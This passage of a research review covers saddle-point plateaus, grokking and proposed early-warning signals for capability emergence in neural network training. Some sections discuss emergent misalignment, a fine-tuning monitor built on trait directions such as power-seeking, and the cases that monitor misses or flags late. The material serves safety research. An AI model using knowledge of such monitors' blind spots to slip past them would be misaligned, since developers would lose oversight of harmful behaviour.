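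The proof assumes unlimited data, very long sequences and a single head. In experiments with the same simple architecture on Wikipedia text and children's stories, attention first concentrated on common tokens and then moved away from them, as the theory predicts. That pattern is consistent with a saddle but could have other causes.

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) test this more directly, with several heads, in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*. The next token in their task depends on three groups of earlier positions, each less important than the one before. All the heads first learned to attend to the most important group. Then one head moved to the second group, and later another moved to the third. At the end of the first stage, the network's predictions were close to those of a transformer given only the first group. At the end of the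 second stage, they were close to those of a transformer given the first two. This fits the account of Zhang and colleagues, in which a network near a saddle computes what a smaller network could.

They also varied the starting attention weights in a simplified version of the network. Smaller weights slowed learning, and when the weights started at exactly zero, the network learned only the first pattern. Identical heads, like the identical units described earlier, cannot become different without some small difference to amplify. The halt after the first pattern is hard to explain unless the network is stuck at a saddle, because a slow but steady process would not need a random disturbance to continue.

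Softmax complicates the comparison with deep linear networks. An attention head would need infinitely large differences between its scores to give all its weight to a few tokens, so it can only approach a perfectly focused pattern. As it does, the gradient that could change the pattern shrinks towards zero. Part of a plateau may therefore come from heads that have become too focused, an effect that linear networks don't have.

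Gopalani and Hu's network is probably escaping a saddle, but this is untested. The partial solution, the near-parallel states and the gradual growth of attention all fit that explanation. However, Gopalani and Hu varied the depth, width, number of heads, type of attention and optimizer but not the size of the starting weights, and they did not measure the curvature of the loss. The quiet features also fit a saddle escape, since a carry is of little use without the input bits, but they would fit any process in which a network has to assemble several parts. The Pythia models' behavior only resembles a saddle escape. Their overall loss was not flat when the capabilities appeared, and checkpoints 1,000 steps apart are too infrequent to show whether a small quantity was growing exponentially. Barez and colleagues likewise consider the link between specialized heads and saddle-to-saddle dynamics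 not fully established in realistic transformers.

Several tests could show whether the weights are near a saddle during a given plateau. If they are, the gradient should be small, the loss should curve downward in a few directions, and the weights should later leave along one of them. Pushing the weights slightly in such a direction should shorten the plateau, and repeatedly cancelling their movement along it should prolong the plateau.

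Changing the size of the starting weights is another test. If two small factors have to grow together, making both ten times smaller should lengthen the plateau by a fixed amount. With three factors, as in Singh and colleagues' model, it should make the plateau about ten times longer. The test would require plain gradient descent, because Adam takes relatively large steps even when gradients are tiny. In a language model, researchers would also have to measure the gradient and curvature on the examples that need the capability, since the rest of the training data keeps the weights moving even if the capability is stuck.

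## Flat loss after the training data have been fitted

A network near a saddle point has not yet fitted its training data. The loss can also go flat later, when the network already gets every training example right. Some of these runs show grokking, in which accuracy on unseen data stays very low for a long time and then rises to nearly 100 per cent.

### Memorizing first, generalizing later

Power, Burda and colleagues discovered the effect in small transformers trained to fill in missing entries in tables of arithmetic (*Grokking*, 2022). In their best-known example, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps. But it showed almost no sign of generalizing until step 100,000, and needed nearly a million steps to do as well on the other half. On another task, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table available for training,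 removing 1 per cent of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent. With more data, the training and held-out curves stayed closer together.

Even a model with a single layer of weights, which has no saddle to pass, can behave like this. Suppose it predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the correct answer is $x_1$, and $x_2$ happens to be zero in every training example. Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If $x_1$ has an average square of one, the weights obey

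$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = (1-w_1) - \lambda w_1, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = -\lambda w_2$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of decay. Let $\lambda$ be 0.001, and start $w_1$ at 0 and $w_2$ at 10. The squared error on the training data falls below 0.01 by time 2.3. On new examples with $x_2 = 1$, it stays near 100 long after that and does not fall below 0.01 until about time 4,600. The training data contain no information about $w_2$, so only weight decay changes it, and the training loss stays flat meanwhile. On a saddle plateau, by contrast, the gradient from the training data drives the hidden growth. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that linear regression with random starting weights and weight decay can have a long delay of this kind.

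In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network was doing during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs. The finished network turned each number into angles on a circle, at five main frequencies, and added the angles. They then measured, throughout training, how well the network did using only those frequencies and how much worse it did on its training data without them.

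The network memorized the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until pass 9,400, it relied increasingly on the angle method, but its training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped only in the next 4,600 passes, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. These networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization, although the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. The two measures required knowing the finished network's frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the test loss would drop.

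### Twenty runs with a level loss

Earlier studies mostly followed networks whose training loss had become very small. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan asked whether a network could also improve while its cross-entropy stayed level well above zero. In their main experiment, a network with 512 hidden ReLU units learned addition modulo 31. Each of the twenty runs used new random starting weights and trained on a new random selection of 768 of the 961 possible pairs of numbers.

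The training loss fell to about 0.8 by around update 1,900, then rose to about 1.5 by update 4,500, the start of a window fixed in advance. From there to update 12,000, the loss varied by less than 8 per cent and every training pair was answered correctly, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7 and 98.4 per cent.

Getting every held-out pair wrong is worse than guessing, which would get about one in 31 right. A likely reason is that the network receives the first and second numbers through separate inputs, so it treats 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 as different pairs. When the first number is 5, the answer is 14 only if the second is 9. So if 5 + 9 is held out, no training pair with 5 first or 9 second has the answer 14. A network that has learned only which answers go with each number in each position will therefore tend to avoid the correct answer.

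The features became useful before the network's own answers improved. By update 6,000, a refit using only the training pairs had passed 70 per cent held-out accuracy, while the network itself was still below 6 per cent. The refit was first measured at 90 per cent at update 6,500 in every run, and the network reached that level between updates 9,631 and 11,665.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also measured how much of the variation in the hidden units' activity depended only on the correct answer. This share rose from about 2 to 12 per cent over the window, mostly because the total variation fell by about 80 per cent, while the part that depended on the answer grew by 22 to 31 per cent. The refit used a fixed penalty on large output weights, which has a stronger effect when features are small, so some of its improvement may have come from smaller features rather than better ones.

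The loss did fall by 1.5 to 3.4 per cent as held-out accuracy rose from 10 to 90 per cent. Every update used all the training pairs, so there was no batch noise and a sensitive monitor could have detected this fall, but only while the capability was already emerging.

A further registered test, using addition modulo 23, examined whether even this small fall was necessary. The prediction was that at least 18 of 20 runs would reach 90 per cent held-out accuracy with essentially no fall in loss, but only 10 did. A second registered test, on new runs, required only 50 per cent accuracy, and all 20 passed.

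### How the loss can stay level while the features change

Cross-entropy depends on how far the correct answer's score is above the others. If $z_c$ is the score for answer $c$ and $y$ is the correct answer, the loss on one example is

$$\ell = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{c\neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_c)}\Big)$$

Suppose there are 31 possible answers and the correct one scores 2.2 higher than each of the others. The loss is then 1.46, about the level in the experiment. Doubling every score would reduce the loss to 0.31 and halving every score would raise it to 2.40, but the correct answer would still score highest. The training loss therefore measures only how confident the network is about the training pairs, not whether it memorizes or adds to produce that confidence.

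Normally, gradient descent would keep increasing the scores and the loss would keep falling. Weight decay limits this. In these experiments, each layer's weights $W$ followed

$$W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,W_t + \eta\,D_t$$

where $D_t$ is an update direction computed from the gradient and scaled to a length of exactly one. The step size $\eta$ was 0.03. The decay $\lambda$ was 0.2 for the output layer and 0.015 for the hidden layer.

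Weight decay shortens the weights by $\eta\lambda\lVert W\rVert$ at each update, and the new step lengthens them by at most $\eta$, so their norm cannot stay above $1/\lambda$. For the output layer this limit is 5, and the layer's measured norm during the window was between 4.997 and 5.000. The output layer could still change direction, but it could no longer increase the network's confidence by growing.

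The hidden layer was changing much more. Its initial random weights were very large, with a total size of about 768. Under the settings above, decay had reduced these to about 101 by the start of the window, and earlier training steps could have added at most 58, so most of the layer was still left over from the random start. By the end of the window, decay had reduced the initial weights to less than 4, while the layer's total size was about 57. Training had therefore replaced nearly all of the hidden layer while the loss stayed almost level.

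The fixed-length steps kept the weights moving but did not by themselves keep the loss flat. For the hidden layer, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used a version of Muon, an optimizer that moves the weights equally far along every singular direction of the gradient. When they replaced it with an ordinary gradient scaled to a fixed length, in networks with three hidden layers, the loss kept falling while the networks generalized. None of these 20 runs passed the test for a flat recovery, but all 20 matching runs with the original method did.

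Kumar and Sankaranarayanan had to search for settings that gave a flat loss. Their first search, of 96 runs with addition modulo 17, found none that were suitable. They chose the settings for the main experiment from a second search of 48 runs, partly by looking at held-out accuracy. They then fixed these settings and the window before starting the twenty runs, so the result is reliable for those settings, but it cannot be used to estimate how common such plateaus are. With the same type of network and larger moduli (47, 61 and 101), no run passed a stricter test, and the networks still got some training pairs wrong.

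They could also make the training loss rise instead of fall as held-out accuracy improved. In a one-block transformer learning addition modulo 113, the training loss fell by 7 to 10 per cent while held-out accuracy rose. They then multiplied the outputs by a number that started at 2 and gradually decreased towards 1. In all ten runs with this change, the network still got every training pair right and held-out accuracy still rose to at least 99.9 per cent, but the training loss increased by a median of 33 per cent during that rise.

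These transformers also show that a refit does not always give early warning. The ordinary refit reached 50 per cent held-out accuracy a median of 1,200 updates after the network did. It treated all 56 possible frequencies as equally important, although the features contained useful information at only a few. A refit limited to the eight strongest frequencies in the training data reached that accuracy a median of 700 updates before the network.

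### What the theorems add

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved two theorems about networks with one hidden layer. Both assume specially constructed starting weights, and nobody has proved that training from random weights would reach them.

In the first theorem, the modulus is a prime of at least 101, and the training set is slightly less than half of all pairs, chosen by a rule based on the difference between the two numbers. Held-out accuracy rises from zero to 100 per cent while training accuracy stays at 100 per cent and the loss varies by less than 0.45 per cent, remaining just below the level for guessing. The network includes hidden units that respond only to held-out pairs and push it towards wrong answers. As weight decay shrinks these units, the network begins to answer the held-out pairs correctly.

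In the second theorem, the training set is a random sample of about four fifths of the pairs, and the loss can stay near any chosen positive level, however low. A refit generalizes from the first update onwards, but the network generalizes only at the end of the window. The theorem applies only when the modulus $p$ is above some unspecified value, and it then holds with probability at least $1 - 2/\sqrt{p}$ over the choice of training set.

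The networks in the theorems are far wider than the ones in the experiments. For a modulus of 101, the first theorem requires at least 515,302 hidden units. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tried the same training set with 512 units and random starting weights, the refit reached perfect held-out accuracy by update 40,000. The network itself reached only 25 to 47 per cent and still got a few training pairs wrong. The theorems show that a flat loss is compatible with this kind of improvement, but the evidence that it happens from random starting weights is experimental.

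### What a held-out test can catch

Once a grokking network starts to generalize, a test on unseen examples will show it, even if the training loss is flat. The same test would not have detected the latent progress at update 6,000 in the main experiment, or during the 8,000 passes in which Nanda and colleagues' network was learning its method of addition. On a saddle plateau, performance on unseen examples is usually as flat as the training loss.

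Readers can draw different conclusions from held-out loss than from held-out accuracy. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan plotted the held-out loss but reported their results as accuracy. In the division example of Power and colleagues, the held-out loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) also describes an early rise in test loss as usual for grokking. Engineers would normally take such a rise as a sign of overfitting and might stop training. Anyone who later resumed training from that checkpoint could get a capability that the developers had never seen.

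The held-out examples have to differ from the training examples in more than form. Someone who has memorized that 5 plus 9 is 14 can answer 9 plus 5 without knowing how to add. When the transformers learning addition modulo 113 first fitted all their training pairs, they were right on 28 per cent of the held-out pairs whose reverse was in the training data and on 0.06 per cent of the others.

### How far this applies to language models

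Large language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times, which leaves little room for the training loss and the held-out loss to differ. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) likewise contrasts grokking with typical large-scale training, where the test curve closely follows the training curve. Outside arithmetic, researchers have produced a milder form of grokking in image recognition. In one experiment from *Omnigrok* (2022), accuracy on new handwritten digits levelled off at 30 to 40 per cent and later rose to about 75 per cent, while training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The delayed rise required unusually large starting weights.

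In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), Li, Fan and Zhou report the main evidence for grokking in a language model of practical size. They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on most of its data about once. They found no general delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. But when they matched groups of training texts with similar test questions, accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the texts had levelled off.

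There are reasons to doubt that this is grokking. Li and colleagues grouped texts by when their loss settled, and questions by when the model began to answer them consistently. This grouping would make the loss curves look flat and the accuracy curves look sudden even if the two were unrelated. They also acknowledge that the loss on some texts can settle before the model has seen them, which cannot be memorization in the usual sense. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) objects that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the improvement may not come from the original training alone.

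Muckatira and colleagues instead trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested them on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For five types of grammar, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy sooner on sentences whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text. The difference was larger than random splits of the sentences would explain. But those phrases probably also contain more common words, which could make the sentences easier. The experiment covered only the first 2,000 steps, when a language model's loss is normally falling fast, so it is not evidence of improvement on a plateau.

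Repeating data more often would make grokking more plausible, and developers have more reason to repeat it because high-quality human text on the internet is rapidly running out, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies pretraining when text is limited but computing power is not, and one option is to make more passes over the same text. There seems to be no public figure for how many passes the current leading models make. Even ten would be far fewer than the thousands in the arithmetic experiments, and a language model trained on varied text never predicts every next word correctly. Grokking is therefore unlikely to explain a flat loss over a whole pretraining run. It is more plausible in fine-tuning, where developers may repeat a small set of examples many times.

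## Signals that can warn earlier than the loss

A useful early signal has to rise before the loss falls and stay low in runs where the capability never appears. Researchers have proposed many candidates, but most studies test them only on runs in which the capability eventually appeared. These studies show that the signal rose beforehand, but not whether it would have risen anyway. The candidates also differ in how much computation they take and how much an observer has to know about the capability in advance.

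### Noise along a mode

Random batches disturb each mode's amplitude slightly as it grows. As explained earlier, in a two-layer network this disturbance peaks too late to warn of the drop in loss. The general formula that Corlouer and colleagues derived for the variance per unit of time, with $L$ weight matrices, shows that extra layers do not help:

$$D = \frac{\eta L^2}{b}\,\left(2(s-u)^2 + \sigma^2\right)u^{4(L-1)/L}$$

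Here $\sigma$ measures random errors in the training answers, and $\eta$ and $b$ are the learning rate and batch size, as before.

If the training answers contain no errors, the noise peaks at

$$u^* = \frac{2(L-1)}{3L-2}\,s$$

At every depth, most of the drop in loss has already happened by then.

| Weight matrices | Amplitude at the peak, as a share of full strength | Fall in the mode's loss by then |
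|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 57% | 82% |
| 4 | 60% | 84% |
| Very many | 67% | 89% |

Errors in the training answers delay the peak further. In a two-layer network with a mode of strength 1, the peak moves from 50 to 60 per cent when $\sigma$ is 0.4. When $\sigma$ is above 0.5, there is no peak, because the noise keeps rising until the network has learned the mode.

The noise starts to rise long before its peak, so in principle an observer could extrapolate from early measurements. But these measurements require knowing the mode's input pattern $v$ and output pattern $q$. With both known, it is easier to calculate the amplitude directly from the weights, as $q^TW_2W_1v$ in a two-layer network, and this shows the same growth.

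In simulations of four-layer networks, the measured noise was close to the formula's prediction even though the layers did not fully meet its assumptions of balance and alignment. The formula also treats training as a continuous process. In *Stochastic learning flow*, Schmid and Murray (2026) derived equations that account for a finite step size. At large learning rates and small batch sizes, the equations predicted the learning curves of a deep linear network far more accurately than gradient flow.

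### Examples whose losses move together

Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, propose a signal that does not require knowing the modes. They choose a fixed set of examples, called a probe set, and record the loss on each one at set intervals during training. From the most recent of these recordings, a sliding window, they compute the covariance between the losses on every pair of examples:

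$$C_{ij} = \mathrm{Cov}_t\big(\ell_i(t),\,\ell_j(t)\big)$$

A large positive entry means that the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ rise and fall together. Two numbers summarize the matrix. The spectral heat capacity is the variance of its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, and the participation ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

which is roughly the number of independent patterns in the fluctuations. With four examples and eigenvalues of 1, 1, 1 and 1, the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. With eigenvalues of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is the same, but the heat capacity is 2.4 and the participation ratio is 1.2, because nearly all the movement follows a single pattern.

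The covariance matrix of per-example losses could give an early warning because a new skill affects many examples at once. When the weights begin to move in the direction that produces the skill, the losses on those examples should begin to move together, even if the skill does not work yet. The matrix can also detect changes that cancel in the average. If the loss on one example rises by 0.1 while the loss on another falls by 0.1, the average stays the same but the covariance changes.

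In the simplest deep linear network, with a single mode and no errors in the answers, the matrix adds very little. The loss on every example is proportional to $(s-u)^2$, so all the losses move together from the first step and the participation ratio is always 1. The matrix then shows only how much the losses changed during the window, which the average loss on the same fixed examples would also show. The matrix becomes more informative when several modes affect different examples.

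Hennick and Corlouer also draw on the theory of critical slowing down, which ecologists and climate scientists use to look for tipping points. Suppose random disturbances keep pushing a system away from the bottom of a valley with curvature $\kappa$. The time the system takes to return and the variance of its position are both proportional to $1/\kappa$. If the valley gradually flattens until $\kappa$ is a hundredth of its original value, both become a hundred times larger, and an observer can see this before the system leaves the valley.

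Some transitions give no such warning. If a second, deeper valley exists elsewhere, the system can jump to it while the first valley is still steep, as when a supercooled liquid freezes. Hennick and Corlouer accept that nobody can predict these jumps from growing fluctuations. An observer can at best detect the first small piece of the new state, like the first crystal in the liquid. They put deep linear networks in this group because the weights have to find a narrow direction and then grow along it. The mathematics of saddle points supports this. At the saddle, the curvature along an unlearned mode of a two-layer network is $-s$ from the beginning, so nothing flattens as the drop approaches.

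They tested the signal on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. In each case they already knew when the change occurred, and the heat capacity spiked before it with almost no tuning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, objects that they report no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparison with simpler signals.

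The signal takes little compute because it needs only the model's losses on the probe set, not gradients. Choosing the probe set is difficult. If none of its examples require the new skill, the matrix will not show it, so the observer still has to guess which capabilities might appear.

### The local learning coefficient

Another approach measures the shape of the loss around the current weights. Near a minimum, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest value shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, these settings span an interval of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is one half. With loss $w^4$, the loss is flatter near the minimum and $\lambda$ is one quarter. A low coefficient means many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost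 unchanged.

To estimate the local learning coefficient, researchers randomly move a copy of the weights around near a checkpoint and measure how much the average loss rises. This takes a separate sampling run for every checkpoint. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) used 10,000 sampling steps per estimate for linear networks with only about a thousand parameters, and the right step size varied between networks. The estimates can be accurate, though. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) recovered the known values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

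Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient while training a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided the run into five stages at the points where its smoothed curve levelled off. During these stages the model learned which words tend to follow each other, then learned common phrases, and then formed the attention heads needed for copying. The stages correspond well to changes inside the model, but they were identified from the finished curve. The theory behind the method also gives no reason to expect the coefficient to change before the model does.

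### Signals tested on grokking

The longest claimed warnings come from studies of grokking. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) tested how much the order of two training steps matters. Xu took a step on batch A and then one on batch B, repeated this from the same starting weights in the reverse order, and measured the distance between the two resulting sets of weights. If the loss had no curvature, the order would make no difference. Each measurement takes four forward and backward passes, and Xu made five measurements every 100 to 500 steps.

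One task was to translate commands such as "jump twice" into a list of actions. The alarm came 800 to 112,000 steps before generalization in 11 of the 12 runs that generalized, and the remaining run had no alarm.

Most of the variation in these lead times reflects how long the network took to generalize, because the alarms all came between steps 700 and 3,000, whereas generalization came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. Even an alarm set to go off at step 1,000 in every run would have had similar lead times. On a second task, predicting how deeply brackets are nested, one run had its alarm at step 1,000 and generalized at step 44,000, while another with the same settings had its alarm at step 13,500 and generalized at step 29,000.

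The alarm rule might also raise false alarms. It requires a tenfold rise in curvature and a minimum level. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in control runs that never generalized, so some of these runs might have triggered it. The evidence that the measurement is related to the cause of grokking is better. When Xu suppressed the part of the gradient outside the main directions of training, generalization came later or not at all.

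*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) reports a similarly early signal. The signal compares how tightly a clustering model fits the network's internal features with the threshold at which a single cluster should split into several. On modular arithmetic, it crossed this threshold within about 40 steps, thousands of steps before test accuracy moved. But the delay between the crossing and generalization depended on weight decay, and without weight decay none of three runs generalized. Such an early crossing is therefore little help in predicting when the network will generalize, or whether it will.

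Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, measured both lead times and false alarms. They recorded the probability that a small transformer gave to the correct answer on each of 100 training examples. They then fitted a linear model to changes in the spread of these probabilities over short windows. A large fitting error means that training is no longer changing in a simple, regular way. They tested several alarm rules on five runs that grokked and twelve that did not.

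| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error reaches 5 times its baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Error reaches 10 times its baseline in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Error reaches 20 times its baseline once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

The middle rule, which was fixed in advance, raised ten alarms, six of them false. The same rule missed every grokking run in another set with different random seeds.

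Howe also began with grokking, using 466 runs. A forecasting rule that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new runs of the same kind. It failed when Howe changed the training method so that the size of the weights no longer tracked progress, because the change disrupted the measurements that had prevented false alarms. Another signal, which needed no labelled data, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a follow-up test it raised false alarms, and it turned out to detect mostly the changes Howe had made to the training.

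### The heads behind copying

Signals based on general properties of training don't use information about what the network is learning. If researchers know how a capability works, they can look for a precursor, an internal structure that forms before the capability and is needed for it. The best-understood case is transformers' ability to continue a repeated passage.

If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later contains "Ada" again, an induction head copies "Lovelace" from the earlier passage. To find "Lovelace", it uses information about which token came before each position. A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies this information by attending from every token to the one before it. Hoogland and colleagues saw previous-token heads form first and induction heads form in the next stage.

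To score an induction head, researchers show the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice. During the repeat, they measure how much attention the head gives to the token that followed the current one the first time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that this score rises abruptly and the model's copying accuracy rises slightly later.

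They also found a formula for when it happens. If $B$ is the number of texts in a batch and $C$ the number of tokens in each text, induction heads begin to form after about

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates. With texts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates for batches of 16 and about 780 for batches of 512. The size of the model made no significant difference. Predicted and observed times, counted in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Part of this is automatic, because the number of tokens per update enters both sides of the comparison.

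Developers could use this formula before training begins. But it gives the same result for every run with the same settings, and finding it required many runs in which induction heads had already formed.

### Forecasting when copying appears

Howe tested whether the previous-token head could predict the differences between individual runs. The main experiment trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language in which passages often repeated at varying distances. Howe counted copying as present once repetition improved a model's predictions by at least 2 nats (a unit of cross-entropy) in two consecutive tests. The runs met this threshold between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

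The alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. The order of the alarms closely matched the order in which the runs learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977), and the median lead time was 975 steps. A loss threshold chosen with hindsight had the same rank correlation, but its median lead time was 50 steps, and at worst its alarm came 25 steps late. A rule can therefore rank runs almost perfectly even if it only detects that a run is learning to copy as it happens. The loss threshold's short lead time is consistent with the calculations for linear networks, where a loss alarm comes late in the wait.

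This comparison may even have favored the loss, because the artificial language was full of repetition. A capability that few training examples require would lower the average loss much less.

Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn to copy. Ten saw the same language without repeated passages, and five had only one layer, which is not enough for an induction head. None triggered the alarm. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form in the ten two-layer models anyway and cause false alarms, but none formed, because in this language knowing the previous token helped only with copying.

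Howe then used 15 of the 30 runs to set a forecast range of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and checked it on the other 15. Three blind tests followed, with the rule fixed and published before the new runs began.

| Test | Runs that learned to copy within the forecast interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings, other half of the runs | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model and less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
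| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate, with a proportional interval | 5 of 5 | none |

The forecast is modestly useful. All 30 runs learned to copy within 1,750 steps of one another, so anyone who had seen a few could have guessed the time fairly well without the alarm. The alarm narrowed this range to 300 steps.

Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the appearance of copying. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the total time to copying, with a median of 84 per cent. For the last test, Howe therefore switched to forecasting that copying would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. For an alarm at step 5,000, the interval runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800. Nobody has explained why the fraction is so stable.

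Public language models show the same order of events. At 1 billion tokens of training, OLMo-2 had formed the previous-token head but could not yet copy. It could copy by the next checkpoint Howe examined, at 21 billion tokens. In four of five Pythia training runs, the previous-token alarm came earlier than the best loss threshold. But all five runs learned to copy at the same point, about 2.1 billion tokens, so they can't show whether the alarm predicts differences between runs. Many public models lack early enough checkpoints for such a test. Aoyama and colleagues note that the first checkpoint of the original OLMo came after 4 billion tokens, probably too late to see induction heads form.

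### When the precursor forms for another reason

A precursor can be necessary for a capability without being sufficient, so it may appear in models that never gain the capability. To test this, Howe built a second kind of artificial language in which the next token depended partly on the previous one, so a previous-token head was useful even without copying. All ten models trained on this language without the conditions for copying formed the head, at steps 650 to 4,400, and triggered the alarm.

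Howe had prepared a combined rule that required both the previous-token head and a small improvement in copying at the same test. It raised no false alarms in these ten models or in the ten earlier ones that had seen no repetition. In ten models that did learn to copy, the warnings came a median of 1,900 steps ahead, and their order exactly matched the order in which the models learned.

The combined rule depends partly on a sensitive test of the capability. The alarm cannot go off until copying has begun to improve, so it warns that a weak ability is about to become a strong one. This could still be useful to developers, but they would need to know which capability to test for and have a graded test for it.

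In a real run, a monitor could also miss a dangerous capability if the model gained it without the expected precursor. Howe's first version of the artificial language repeated passages at predictable distances, so models could continue them by position alone, without an induction head. Howe noticed this shortcut in early trials and removed it.

### A monitor for fine-tuned language models

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested an internal signal for emergent misalignment in larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment is a change in how a model behaves rather than in what it can do.

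They found seven directions in each model's internal features, one each for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. To find each direction, they compared the model's features under instructions that encouraged the trait with those under instructions that opposed it. At every checkpoint during fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average features had moved along each direction. A statistical model, fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs, predicted the rate of harmful answers from these seven numbers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if the measured rate was above 6 per cent.

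On three new sets of training data, the internal monitor missed 1.8 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of the safe ones. A monitor based on training loss missed 47.0 per cent and wrongly flagged 15.9 per cent. But the internal monitor gave almost no advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen, and afterwards in four. It is mainly useful for deciding, with little computation, which checkpoints need a full test.

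The monitor also needed recalibration when the model changed. Without adjustment, it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After Nghiem and colleagues refitted it on other fine-tuning runs of that model, it missed 16.4 per cent. Refitting did not make the monitor reliable when fine-tuning started from an already misaligned model.

### What stands in the way for large training runs

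Howe's forecasts are the strongest evidence that an internal signal can give earlier warning than the loss, but they concern one capability, copying, in very small models. Copying is unusual because researchers know which heads produce it and in what order they form. They do not know this for most dangerous capabilities, such as planning a cyberattack, which probably draw on many skills. A precursor for one of those skills might form long before the other skills do, or in models that never acquire them.

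Another obstacle is that a developer usually trains a large model only once. Howe needed a set of similar runs to learn how long copying would take to appear after the alarm. The developer of a large model would have to calibrate the monitor on smaller models and assume that the 84 per cent fraction, or whatever fraction applied to the new capability, stayed the same. Howe's results with grokking are discouraging, because thresholds fitted on one kind of task did not work on another.

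Developers would also need runs in which the capability could not appear, to estimate the false-alarm rate. Howe suggests making them by removing the training data that a capability depends on. This is practical for small models, but harder for a capability that a model could learn from many parts of the data. Even Howe's 33 blocked runs leave considerable uncertainty, because with no false alarms in 33 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent. Someone monitoring a hundred capabilities at that rate would expect about nine false alarms in a run where none of them appeared.

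## How well loss predicts capability, and how developers check training runs

Developers can forecast the loss of a large training run from small ones, which gives the loss a practical advantage over internal signals. If models with the same loss always had the same capabilities, developers could use that forecast to predict capabilities, even when the loss curve has no plateaus or sudden drops.

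### What the level of the loss predicts

The usual formula for the pretraining loss of a language model with $p$ parameters, trained on $d$ tokens, is

$$L(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Researchers fit the five Greek constants to the results of small models. The constant $\epsilon$ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its dataset became. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that the formula works even for models with 4 million parameters, but only after extensive tuning. With four combinations of learning rate and other training settings at each scale, they could see no pattern. With 256 combinations, a formula fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters was accurate for one with 268 million. They still warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss.

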